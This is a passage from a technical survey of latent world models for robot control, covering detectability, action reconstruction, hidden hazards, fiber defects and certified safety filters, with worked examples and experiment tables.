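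SIGReg, the penalty that spreads latent states into a bell curve, does not prevent this. If the recorded speeds follow a bell curve, the encoder can satisfy the penalty by rescaling them. An encoder that keeps only the lean also allows exact predictions, so the prediction loss is zero for both the useful encoder and the useless one.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove a general version of this result: for some linear systems and training data, an encoder can minimise both the prediction loss and the SIGReg penalty while discarding every direction in which the state does not die out by itself. As in the cart example, the proof constructs an encoder that keeps only the part of the state that dies out. It shows that training can end this way, but not how often it does.

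Careful data collection may make the problem worse. In one test, the researchers trained an encoder with a single latent number on a linear system with two directions. Each step multiplied deviations by 1.25 in one direction and by 0.85 in the other. The starting deviations were 30 times smaller in the growing direction, because data from a controller that avoids accidents rarely include large dangerous deviations. With SIGReg, the learned model misidentified the growing direction, and the controller built on it failed to stabilise the system.

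### What the latent state has to reveal

Take a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu with latent state z = Fx. The system is *detectable* through the encoder if everything the latent state never reveals dies out by itself. It fails this test if there is a non-zero direction v with

Av = λv, |λ| ≥ 1 and Fv = 0.

Two states that differ by v will differ by λᵗv after t steps under the same actions. This difference does not decay, but it never appears in the latent state.

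For the cart, the encoder can drop the speed but not the lean. If it keeps only the lean (z = p), the push u = −0.7p halves the lean at every step, and the speed decays to zero as the pushes shrink. The encoder can also add the lean and speed together, because a controller can use the history of latent states to separate them. For example, if z = p + q goes from 3 to 2.9 without a push, the lean must have started at 2 and the speed at 1.

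Toso and colleagues prove that detectability is necessary and sufficient for stabilising the system from the latent states. They assume that a controller with access to the full state could stabilise it and that the observations reveal the state over time. If there is a hidden direction v, runs started from x and x + v produce the same latent states, so the controller chooses the same actions in both. The difference between the two runs, λᵗv, does not shrink to zero, so at least one run fails to settle. If there is no such direction, the controller can run a copy of the system and correct it whenever the observed latent state differs from the expected one. The copy's state converges to the true state, so the controller can use it to choose actions.

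A safety filter has the same problem. Suppose the cart can push with a strength of at most 0.1 and the pole has fallen once p exceeds 1. With the strongest correction, p′ = 1.2p − 0.1, which is larger than p whenever p is above 0.5. A lean of 0.4 is therefore safe, but at 0.6 the pole will fall whatever the cart does. If z = q, the two leans have the same latent state whenever the speeds are equal, so any value function computed from z gives them the same value.

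### Training the encoder to reveal the actions

The remedy that Toso and colleagues propose is to train a third network, D, to reconstruct the actions. It receives only the first and last latent states of a recorded stretch of H steps and outputs all H actions in between. Its loss is

(1/H) × average of ‖D(z₀, z_H) − (u₀, …, u_(H−1))‖².

The encoder trains on both this loss and the prediction loss, so it has to retain information about how actions change the scene. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses the one-step version, which recovers each action from two consecutive latent states.

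The theorem behind the remedy covers linear systems with linear encoders and decoders. It assumes that the recorded actions vary freely in every direction from almost every starting state. If the decoder D then reconstructs the actions without error, the encoder keeps every direction in which actions can move the state within H steps.

The proof starts from a fixed initial state. A list of actions a changes the final state by Ca, where C is a matrix built from A and B, and changes the final latent state by FCa. The actions can be reconstructed exactly only if different lists always produce different final latent states, which means that FC maps only the zero list to zero. If the encoder discards a direction v that actions can produce, then v = Ca for some list a, and FCa = Fv = 0. So a is zero, and therefore v is zero too, which means that the encoder discards no nonzero direction that actions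 can produce.

The conditions are more restrictive than they look. In the cart example with H = 1, the encoder that keeps only the speed allows exact reconstruction, because u = z₁ − 0.5z₀. The theorem holds here but does not prevent the encoder from omitting the lean, because a single push always changes the lean and the speed by the same amount, so it cannot change the lean alone. Two pushes can. For example, a push of 1 followed by a push of −0.5 leaves the speed at zero and the lean at 0.7. But D then has to recover two independent pushes from the final latent state, so that state needs at least two numbers, which is enough to represent the whole state of the cart.

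The same count applies to any linear system in which a single action number can steer all n numbers of the state. Producing a purely unstable direction takes n steps, and exact reconstruction over n steps requires at least n latent numbers. The theorem therefore never guarantees, for these systems, that an encoder that compresses the state keeps the unstable directions. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that exact reconstruction is an idealised case, and in practice they use the loss as a soft constraint on the encoder.

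A second theorem suggests why this pressure might favour the dangerous directions. Under further assumptions about how strongly actions excite the unstable directions, the effects of actions over a long horizon lie mostly along those directions. With H = 5, the first push's effect on the cart's lean grows to 2.07 times its initial size by the end of the horizon, while its effect on the speed shrinks to 0.06 times its initial size. Larger effects are easier to recover despite noise and network errors. But the theorem covers only the sizes of the effects and does not prove that training selects the largest. Without noise, an encoder that keeps only the lean and one that keeps only the speed would each reveal one combination of the five pushes. If the pushes were independent and equally variable, both encoders would have the same best reconstruction loss.

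### Balancing a pole and walking

Toso and colleagues tested the remedy on CartPole, a nonlinear simulation of a cart and pole with four state variables. They used the learned models with three control methods. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) computes a fixed feedback rule from a linear approximation of the predictor near the upright position. The cross-entropy method searches for actions by sampling, and gradient-based planning improves a single action sequence by following the slope of its predicted objective. Each condition had ten trials of 300 steps. A trial succeeded if the final state was within a set distance of upright, and the last column gives the share of steps on which the LQR controller kept the state within that distance.

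| Model | LQR success | Sampling success | Gradient success | Steps near upright, LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% | 20.2% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| One-step prediction, action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Multi-step prediction, action reconstruction, SIGReg | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

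The contrast under LQR is large, even with ten trials per condition and a single training seed. But the SIGReg encoders must still have kept enough information about the pole's lean, because the sampling planner balanced the pole from their latent states in every trial. LQR failed because the linear approximation of the latent dynamics was poor near the upright position. The researchers likewise note that frequent replanning can compensate for poor local dynamics, whereas LQR depends on them directly.

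Besides images, the encoder received all four state variables as numbers. Removing these numbers from models with a frozen iBOT image encoder reduced success to zero with all three controllers. When the images were removed instead, action reconstruction gave 80 per cent LQR success with a transformer predictor and none with a simpler network. An informative latent state is therefore not enough if the predictor does not fit the dynamics near the upright position.

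Frozen encoders limit how well multi-step prediction with action reconstruction works. The method reached 100 per cent success under LQR with iBOT features and a trainable layer on top, but no version with DINOv2 features succeeded. Near the upright position, DINOv2 turned a small physical change into a latent change 22 to 26 times as large, while the factor for iBOT was about 1. This made it hard for the predictor to represent the balanced pole as a state at rest.

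The Walker2D test used a simulated two-legged robot. The planner started each search from the actions of an already trained walking policy, then improved them using the learned model. The figures are averages over ten trials.

| Model | Speed | Distance | Final torso height |
|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 3.61 m/s | 14.43 m | 1.21 m |
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0.08 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.98 m |
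| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0.46 m/s | 0.66 m | 0.85 m |
| One-step prediction, action reconstruction | 2.91 m/s | 9.15 m | 0.92 m |

This is stronger evidence than the CartPole result that the remedy helps, because here the sampling planner also failed without it. Even with the remedy, the robot covered only 63 per cent of the distance it covered with the true simulator. Its torso was also lower at the end, which suggests a crouched gait or some falls.

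The remedy made less difference in a maze task where the machine is stable without control. The sampling planner reached the goal in ten of ten trials with one-step prediction and action reconstruction, and in nine of ten with multi-step prediction and SIGReg.

### Hazards that the sensors do not show

In all of these tests, the observations contained the quantity that mattered. When they do not, no encoder can recover it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study two such cases. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not show whether the machine is failing now. For example, a colour camera cannot measure the temperature of a pan. In a *prediction gap*, the observations show a failure only once it happens. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether an opaque bottle is full.

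For estimation gaps, they measure how much of the uncertainty about the label "safe" or "failed" an observation removes. If Y is the label and X the observation, the score is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy. A score of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that it determines the label. The true H(Y | X) is unknown, so the researchers train a linear classifier on the encoded observation and use its average prediction loss instead. This loss cannot be lower than the true value on average, so apart from sampling error the score is a lower bound. A low score may therefore mean that a linear classifier could not extract information that was there.

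Accuracy can hide an estimation gap. If one image in ten shows a failure, a classifier that gives every image a 10 per cent risk will always predict "safe" and be right 90 per cent of the time. Its score is still 0, because it removes no uncertainty about which images show a failure.

The researchers used two tasks with a real robot arm. In one, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax below 72°C. In the other, it tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or filled with rice, and it must not spill any rice. The second sensor is an infrared camera for the wax task and a touch sensor on the gripper for the rice task.

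| Input | Wax: score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Second sensor | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

The colour camera scores low on the wax, although its accuracy looks respectable. It scores high on the rice because it sees every spill once it has happened, so this measure cannot reveal the prediction gap.

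Kim and colleagues look for prediction gaps by running the world model 16 steps ahead and comparing the predicted safety labels with what happened. For the rice, the camera-only model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch 0.991, a negligible difference. But when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times as often. In 50 robot trials with a filled bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once.

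### What helps when a sensor is missing

In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues tested each latent safety filter in 20 trials in which the task policy left the pan on the hotplate. The filter that used both cameras lifted the pan in every trial, while the filter that used only the colour camera lifted it in 15 per cent of trials.

A third model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoder scored only 0.15 on the information measure. The infrared images cannot add temperature information to a colour image, but they may have helped the model learn that lifting the pan cools it. That is enough to choose the right action without knowing when it is needed. Consistent with this, the filter intervened earlier than the one with both cameras, and at more variable temperatures. The main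 success measure counted only whether the arm lifted the pan, so a filter that always lifted it immediately would also have scored 100 per cent.

A simulated version of the task shows what can go wrong without such training. A car starts inside a hot region, and the camera shows damage from overheating only after the car has left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the car in the hot region, where it overheated but the damage never became visible. With infrared images, the filter drove the car out in time. The camera-only filter followed its margin function correctly, but that function measured visible damage instead of heat.

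For the rice, the researchers kept the world model and adjusted the filter's threshold by conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, with a permitted miss rate of 12 per cent. The filter with touch then rejected any action sequence with a predicted spill probability of at least 24 per cent, while the camera-only filter rejected any with at least 2 per cent. The researchers then tested each filter in 50 trials with a filled bottle and 50 with an empty one.

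Both filters allowed a spill in 14 per cent of trials with the filled bottle, close to the permitted rate. With the empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only filter in only 18 per cent. Calibration can therefore limit missed spills even when the model can't predict them, but the filter then blocks most harmless movements too.

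### Measuring the cost of lost information

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure this problem for different encoders in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They label each recorded action a hazard if the fallback policy can no longer prevent a failure after it, and safe otherwise. They then group similar combinations of latent state and action into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

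Suppose a recording has 100 safe actions. One cell holds 50 of them and no hazards, another holds 30 and five hazards, and a third holds 20 and one hazard. The overlap is 50 per cent. A filter that must allow or block each cell as a whole can block all six hazards only by blocking the second and third cells, which also blocks 50 safe actions.

The same count proves the general case. To accept no recorded hazard, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in those cells. By definition, the share of safe actions refused this way is the overlap. This is the smallest share such a filter can refuse on the recorded data, and a filter that refuses only these cells reaches it.

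The overlap depends on cell size. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within one cell, so its refusal rate can be lower than the overlap. The overlap is useful mainly for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

### Three places to use the safety labels

The researchers compared three designs in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each episode has a block at a random position. The images show the block, and the encoders also receive the ball's position and speed as numbers. Each action is a series of five pushes. The fallback policy brakes. Touching a wall or the block counts as a failure.

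In the first design, a safety classifier uses the latent state of the planner's unchanged world model. In the second, the safety labels also help to train the world model, so training favours keeping the information the labels depend on in the planner's encoder. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder trained only for safety. For this comparison, the planner always used the original world model, and only the filter changed. Each filter's threshold was set by conformal calibration so that the filter should accept at most 2 per cent of hazards.

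| Measure | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

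All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards overall, as intended, but the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its reachable goals, but 37 per cent of runs ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block.

The overall miss rate hides a serious weakness in the first two filters. The ball's position and speed are enough to predict many collisions with the fixed walls, so a filter can meet the 2 per cent limit without any information about the block's position. The filter on the planner's latent state missed more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused.

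To check whether the encoders had kept information about the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action. Only the block's position differed, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the jointly trained encoder was correct in both scenes for 10 per cent of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder was correct in both for 86 per cent. Adding the labels to the world model's training therefore did little to preserve information about the block.

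The planner test has two complications. The filter with the separate encoder used a different classifier, which refused 19.4 per cent of safe actions instead of 16.1. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2 per cent bound does not cover actions that a planner chooses.

### Why action reconstruction did not preserve the block

The world model in the maze study followed the design of Toso and colleagues and was trained with their action reconstruction. The encoder still lost the block's position. This is consistent with their theorem, whose guarantee covers only directions that actions can change, since no push moves the block. A decoder can infer the pushes from the ball's movement without information about the block's position, except when the ball hits something.

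Stabilisation theory does not cover the block either. The block's position stays the same from one step to the next, which corresponds to λ = 1. Because the position does not decay to zero by itself, a latent state that omits it fails the detectability test. But the detectability result also assumes that a controller can bring every lasting deviation back to zero, and no controller can do that to the position of an immovable block. A safe controller only has to steer around the block, but it needs the block's position to do so.

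*Sensorimotor World Models* found the same tendency to encode what the actions control in a simpler setting. It trained an encoder with 64 latent dimensions on images of two dots, one moved by the actions and the other moving at random. Almost all the variation in the latent states lay along two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. The paper presents this as an advantage because the encoder leaves out irrelevant movement. But a pedestrian also moves independently of a delivery robot's actions, so an encoder trained this way could leave out the pedestrian too.

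The maze study did not train the same world model without action reconstruction, so it cannot show whether adding it made the model more likely to lose the block. The study covers one environment and one world model, and it trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each. Other models might keep the block, but the result does show that action reconstruction is not enough to preserve every visible hazard.

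## When does a latent certificate hold for the physical system?

A latent safety filter uses the latent state to classify the physical system as safe or unsafe. If an encoder maps pans of wax at 65°C, 70°C and 75°C to the same latent state, the filter has to give all three the same label. When the wax must stay below 72°C, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, that label has to be "unsafe", because any other label would be wrong for the hottest pan.

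A *fiber* is the set of all physical states that share one latent state. A *latent certificate* is a function φ of the latent state that never overstates the true margin on any fiber:

φ(enc(x)) ≤ ℓ(x) for every state x that the machine can reach.

Here enc(x) is the latent state that the encoder assigns to the physical state x. Let the margin ℓ be 72 minus the temperature. The three pans then have margins of 7, 2 and −3, so φ can be at most −3 on their fiber. If the controller never lets the wax reach 75°C, φ can be as high as 2. The best possible certificate therefore depends on both the encoder and the controller. The overlap measure counts such conflicts in recorded data, but a certificate has to be right for every reachable state, including those that were never recorded.

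### What an error in the latent model costs

To remain safe, the machine must also keep φ at or above zero as it moves. The filter can check this only in the latent model, which has errors. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how those errors affect the safety guarantee.

They compare two ways of getting from a physical state to the next latent state. One is to let the real machine take its step and encode the result. The other is to encode the present state and apply the predictor. The model is *approximately conjugate* to the machine if the two results never differ by more than a constant γ:

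‖enc(f(x,u)) − pred(enc(x),u)‖ ≤ γ for every x in the region of interest,

where u is the action that the controller chooses from the latent state. Training reduces an average error, but γ is the worst error over all these states.

Suppose φ is a control barrier function for the latent model, so that under the chosen action its predicted next value is at least (1 − α)φ(z). Let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ. An error of at most γ in the latent state changes φ by at most Lγ, so the real next latent state z′ satisfies

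φ(z′) ≥ (1 − α)φ(z) − Lγ.

If φ(z) is at least −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is at least −(1 − α)Lγ/α − Lγ, which equals −Lγ/α. A machine that starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α therefore keeps it there. With L = 1, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the margin Lγ/α is 0.2, twenty times the one-step error, because the barrier condition corrects only a twentieth of any shortfall per step. A larger α reduces the margin but lets the machine approach the boundary faster. The same formula holds in continuous time, with α as a rate and γ as an error in the latent velocity.

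The theorem also requires that the encoder map no failure state to a latent state where φ is −Lγ/α or higher. Lutkus and colleagues note that an encoder may be unable to distinguish safe states from failures, but they do not measure how much of a problem this is.

The first case study concerns the stability of a cart balancing a pole, with a learned encoder that compresses the four state variables to two. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired resting point, positive elsewhere, and must shrink at every step, here to at most 0.85 times its previous value. By the same argument as for the barrier, model error can keep it from shrinking below Lγ/(1 − 0.85), which is about 3.1 with the estimates L = 25.6 and γ = 0.0183. The largest region that the analysis covers has values up to 6.71, so from the edge of that region the theorem guarantees only that the value will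 roughly halve. In simulation, the system came to rest at the upright position from a much larger region.

Lutkus and colleagues checked the conditions on a grid of sample points, and they acknowledge that this does not rigorously verify stability. Even a Lyapunov value of zero would not prove that the cart is at rest, because other physical states map to the same latent state as the resting point. Under the theory, the cart and pole could move among those states without changing the value.

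The second case study has a complete proof. One car must stay at least 4.5 units away from another that drives at constant velocity. A hand-designed encoder reduces the six state variables to three: the relative position of the cars in two dimensions and the heading of the controlled car. The encoder keeps the information the constraint depends on, because all states that it maps to the same latent state have the same distance between the cars. The latent model leaves out a disturbance with a speed of up to 1, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a required distance, which gives L = 1, and with α = 2 the margin is 0.5. The filter therefore enforces a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. In the simulation, the controlled car reached its goal and kept the required distance even though the disturbance always pushed the cars together at full strength.

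*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to hand-written models. It transfers a barrier from a simple model, in which the controller sets the acceleration directly, to the full dynamics of a quadrotor, and adds a safety margin for the mismatch between the two.

When the model is learned, the margin needed can be too large to be useful. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulate a quadrotor that carries a load on a rod through a gate. Their encoder compresses 16 state variables to eight, and three barriers cover vertical clearance, lateral clearance and the swing of the load. The largest model error in 547 test steps near the gate was 2.46. An error of that size could lower the barrier value for vertical clearance by about 2.7, but the filter's margin was only 0.36. The margins for the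 other two barriers were also too small, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet achieve a certified transfer.

Their filter nevertheless got through the gate without a collision in all five test scenarios. To allow for measurement errors, it checks each barrier for the worst state within a small range around the measured one. A version that checked only the measured state succeeded in one scenario, and a version with a fixed allowance in two. Five scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate. Better sensors would narrow the range of possible states around a measurement, but not the fibers of an encoder that discards the information.

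### An exact model that misses the danger

A small γ is not enough for safety, and even γ = 0 is not. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system that has two state variables. With some of their constants filled in, it is

ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = x₁ − ax₂,

where the dots denote rates of change. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so z = x₁. The true margin depends on both:

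ℓ(x) = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂.

For example, x₁ could be a robot's position, which a camera shows, and x₂ could be how far its battery's temperature is above normal, which the camera does not show. The battery cools by itself if a is positive, while any excess heat causes further heating if a is negative.

With a = −1, u = 0 and the robot standing still at x₁ = 0, two runs can have the same latent state, zero throughout, but different margins. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there and the margin is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ, so the margin is 1 − 0.005eᵗ, which falls below zero after about 5.3 seconds and reaches about −109 after ten.

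The latent model ż = u is exact, so γ = 0. The function 1 − z satisfies the barrier condition and stays at 1 while the true margin falls without limit. Every fiber contains failure states, so the extra condition in the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues fails for every latent state, and the example does not contradict the theorem. No other function of z would do better, because its value at z = 0 is fixed and so cannot stay below a margin that falls without limit.

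A runtime monitor cannot detect the failure from latent states and actions either. Both runs have the same latent states, and therefore the same actions, because the controller chooses its actions from the latent states. Any calculation based on this history gives the same result in both runs, so the monitor raises an alarm in both or in neither. This applies to the comparison of predicted and encoded latent states in *When World Models Lie*, to disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, and to any threshold calibrated on such scores. The remedy is a different encoder, or another sensor if the observations do not contain the missing quantity.

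In the example by Mootz and colleagues, a state variable grows without limit even when no action is taken. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies a different case, in which the filter's own corrections cause the unlimited growth.

### Hidden, unstable and harmful without limit

The impossibility result requires x₂ to be hidden from the latent state, grow by itself, and cause unbounded harm.

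If x₂ influenced the latent state, a monitor could reconstruct x₂. If the first equation were ẋ₁ = u + cx₂, for instance, the monitor could compute x₂ = (ż − u)/c from the latent velocity and the action. This is difficult in practice when c is small. For example, with c = 0.01 the calculation multiplies every error in the measured velocity by 100.

If x₂ decayed by itself, it would stay within a limited range as long as x₁ did, and the designer could subtract the worst case from the barrier.

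A certificate can exist even when a hidden quantity is unstable, as long as that quantity can reduce the margin by only a bounded amount. If 0.5 tanh(x₂) replaces 0.5x₂ in the margin, the term never exceeds 0.5. The function 0.5 − z is then a certificate, and a filter that keeps x₁ at or below 0.5 keeps the machine safe for any value of x₂.

Physical quantities rarely grow forever, so a certificate in this formal sense will usually exist for a real machine, but it may be useless. For example, if none of the pans of wax gets hotter than 75°C, the constant function φ = −3 is a valid certificate for them, even though it classifies no state as safe. The size of the loss therefore matters more in practice than whether it is finite.

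### A bound with two margins

To measure that loss, Mootz and colleagues pick one reference state on each fiber. The *fiber defect* D(z) is the largest amount by which the margin of a reachable state on the fiber falls below the reference state's margin. States with a larger margin do not count, because they are harmless. If the margin is the same everywhere on the fiber, the defect is zero.

Their theorem assumes that φ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, that the model error is at most γ, and that φ does not exceed the margin of any reference state. The designer has to ensure this last condition, called calibration. If the machine starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α, then at all later times

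ℓ(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄),

where D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The proof takes three steps:

1. The margin ℓ(x) is at least the reference state's margin minus D(z), by the definition of the defect.
2. The reference state's margin is at least φ(z), by calibration.
3. φ(z) never falls below −Lγ/α, by the argument of Lutkus and colleagues.

A stable version of the two-variable system illustrates the bound. Let a = 0.8, keep x₁ at 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier 1 − z is then 0.5. Since x₂ drifts towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, it never exceeds its highest starting value of 0.8. If the reference state has x₂ = 0, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model is exact, so only the defect is subtracted from the barrier value, and the true margin is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

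If the hidden variable decays more slowly, it can settle at a higher value. The barrier gives no sign of this.

| Decay rate a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Barrier reads | True margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | 0.5 | no bound |

The right-hand end of the theorem's inequality is never positive, and whenever it is negative the theorem does not rule out failures. In the example with a = 0.8, a filter that only enforces 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 lets x₁ rise to 1. The hidden variable can then approach 1/0.8 = 1.25, which lowers the true margin toward −0.625. The physical system can therefore fail even though the latent constraint still holds.

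The solution is to subtract Lγ/α + D̄ from φ and enforce the result as the new barrier. For example, if the filter keeps x₁ at or below 0.6, the hidden variable stays at or below 0.8, and the true margin never falls below 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. The designer must recheck the barrier condition for the new barrier, because the machine may not have a strong enough action at the new boundary, just as a car that can stop before a wall may not be able to stop ten metres earlier.

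Mootz and colleagues also bound the defect without examining each fiber. Suppose the hidden part of the state starts within V₀ of zero, differences in it shrink at a rate of at least a, and outside influences push it at a speed of at most κ. The hidden part then stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero, so two states on a fiber differ by at most twice that distance. Multiplying this by the steepness of ℓ along the fiber bounds the defect. In the example with a = 0.8, the bound is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8), or about 1.4, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. A designer who relied on this bound would have to reject every state in the example.

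### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, the designer can check in advance whether the defect is finite. Suppose the margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables. The system is *safety-detectable* if the margin does not change along any direction that stays hidden from the latent state forever and grows by itself. In the two-variable system with a negative a, the direction of x₂ is hidden and growing, so a margin of 1 − x₁ passes the test, but 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ fails because it depends on x₂.

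This condition is weaker than detectability, which Toso and colleagues require for stabilisation. Detectability rules out hidden growing directions, but a safety filter can tolerate such directions if the margin does not depend on them.

Mootz and colleagues prove that if the test succeeds, every calibrated barrier carries over to the physical system with a finite loss, and that if the test fails, no continuous certificate exists. Both results require that the machine starts within a bounded region, that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and that every hidden direction either grows or decays. The second also requires that the margin stays bounded above along at least one suitable run. Designers can apply the test before they train a controller or a barrier.

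A better controller cannot change the outcome, even if it remembers all past latent states. As in the detectability proof, it chooses the same actions for two physical states with the same latent history, so it cannot influence the difference between them.

Hidden quantities that neither grow nor decay by themselves need separate treatment. With a = 0 and x₁ held at 0.5, the hidden variable rises by 0.5 every second without limit. The immovable block in the maze study is also such a quantity, but nothing pushes it and the maze limits where it can be, so its fiber defect is finite. A finite defect helps little if the encoder loses the block's position completely, because a certificate then has to treat every place the block could be as a possible collision.

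### Encoders that keep the cart's position

Mootz and colleagues then applied the theory to a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track. The track extends two metres to either side of its centre, and leaving it counts as failure. The margin is ℓ = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres from the centre.

An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity can predict the pole exactly, because without friction the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or velocity. The researchers started two runs with the pole at the same small angle. The cart started at rest in the centre in the first run, and 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, in the second. The latent states were identical throughout, but the first cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

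For the main experiment, the researchers trained 30 pairs of small neural encoders that reduce the four state variables to two. The training data came from 40 runs of an expert controller with access to the full state. Both encoders in each pair learned latent states that could be used to predict latent motion and imitate the expert's actions. One of them was also trained so that a linear formula could recover the cart's position from the latent state. The researchers then built the barrier from this formula.

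The researchers estimated both margins and checked whether the barrier exceeds the combined margin anywhere on the track. The theorem would guarantee safety in that region, called the *corridor*, if the estimates were exact. The barrier is at most 1, at the centre of the track, so a combined margin near 1 leaves little or no corridor. The table uses α = 4.

| Measure | Without position training | With position training |
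|---|---|---|
| Encoders whose controller stayed within limits | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Typical error in recovered position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average model-error margin Lγ/α | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-empty corridor | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error was somewhat higher on average for encoders with position training than for those without, but the ranges of the two groups overlapped widely. Choosing encoders by low model error would therefore, if anything, have favoured the wrong ones. The estimated fiber defects of the two groups did not overlap. Some encoders without position training gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 metres away.

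The figure of 29 out of 30 depends on α, because the model-error margin is Lγ/α. Only 3 of the 30 position-trained encoders had a corridor with α = 1, while 19 had one with α = 2 and all 30 had one with α = 8. None of the other 29 encoders had a corridor at any of these settings, since α does not affect the fiber defect.

Of the 60 controllers, 59 kept the cart on the track, so the corridor counts do not measure how safely the controllers behaved. The other controller, whose encoder had no position training, left the track in one of five runs. The researchers calibrated its barrier on the four successful runs, which gave the barrier a maximum value of 0.28. In the fifth run, the barrier was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track. The defect estimated from the four successful runs was 0.75, so the warning was available before the failure.

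Obtaining such an estimate is harder for a camera-based robot. The encoders in this study received the true state as input, and the position training used the cart's true position. To estimate the defect, Mootz and colleagues compared the true margins of physical states with nearly equal latent states and also searched along the fibers for states with lower margins. Both methods can miss the worst state, and the calibration covers only states the cart visited. The researchers therefore present the estimates as a diagnosis, not a certificate. The controllers in the experiment imitated the expert, and no safety filter enforced the barrier.

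The theorem assumes that the encoder computes each latent state from the current physical state alone. Dreamer's latent state also depends on earlier observations, so the theorem does not directly cover it. The impossibility result assumes that a quantity is completely hidden, but a learned encoder may retain a little information about it. A monitor could then try to reconstruct the quantity from a series of latent states, but Mootz and colleagues leave open how long this would take and how much noise it could tolerate.

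## What can be proved about a learned controller, and under which assumptions?

The corridors in the cart experiment are based on estimates from sampled states. A proof has to cover every state in a region, and training alone cannot provide one. Researchers therefore divide the work between two programs. The *learner* trains a neural network as a candidate certificate, often together with the controller. The *verifier* then tries to prove that the candidate meets its conditions throughout the region. If it finds a state where the proof fails, it returns this *counterexample* to the learner, which trains on it and produces a new candidate.

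The proof does not depend on how the learner found the certificate, so a bad candidate wastes time but does not compromise safety. The loop may run out of time without an answer, which does not show that the controller is unsafe.

### A certificate for random systems

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, apply this method to machines with random disturbances. The machine must reach a target set without first entering the failure set, with probability at least p. Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, is a continuous function R of the state that is low where the prospects are good. It has to meet four conditions:

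1. R is at least 0 everywhere.
2. R is at most 1 at every state where the machine may start.
3. R is at least 1/(1 − p) on the failure set.
4. At every state outside the target where R is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of R is lower than the present one by at least some fixed ε > 0.

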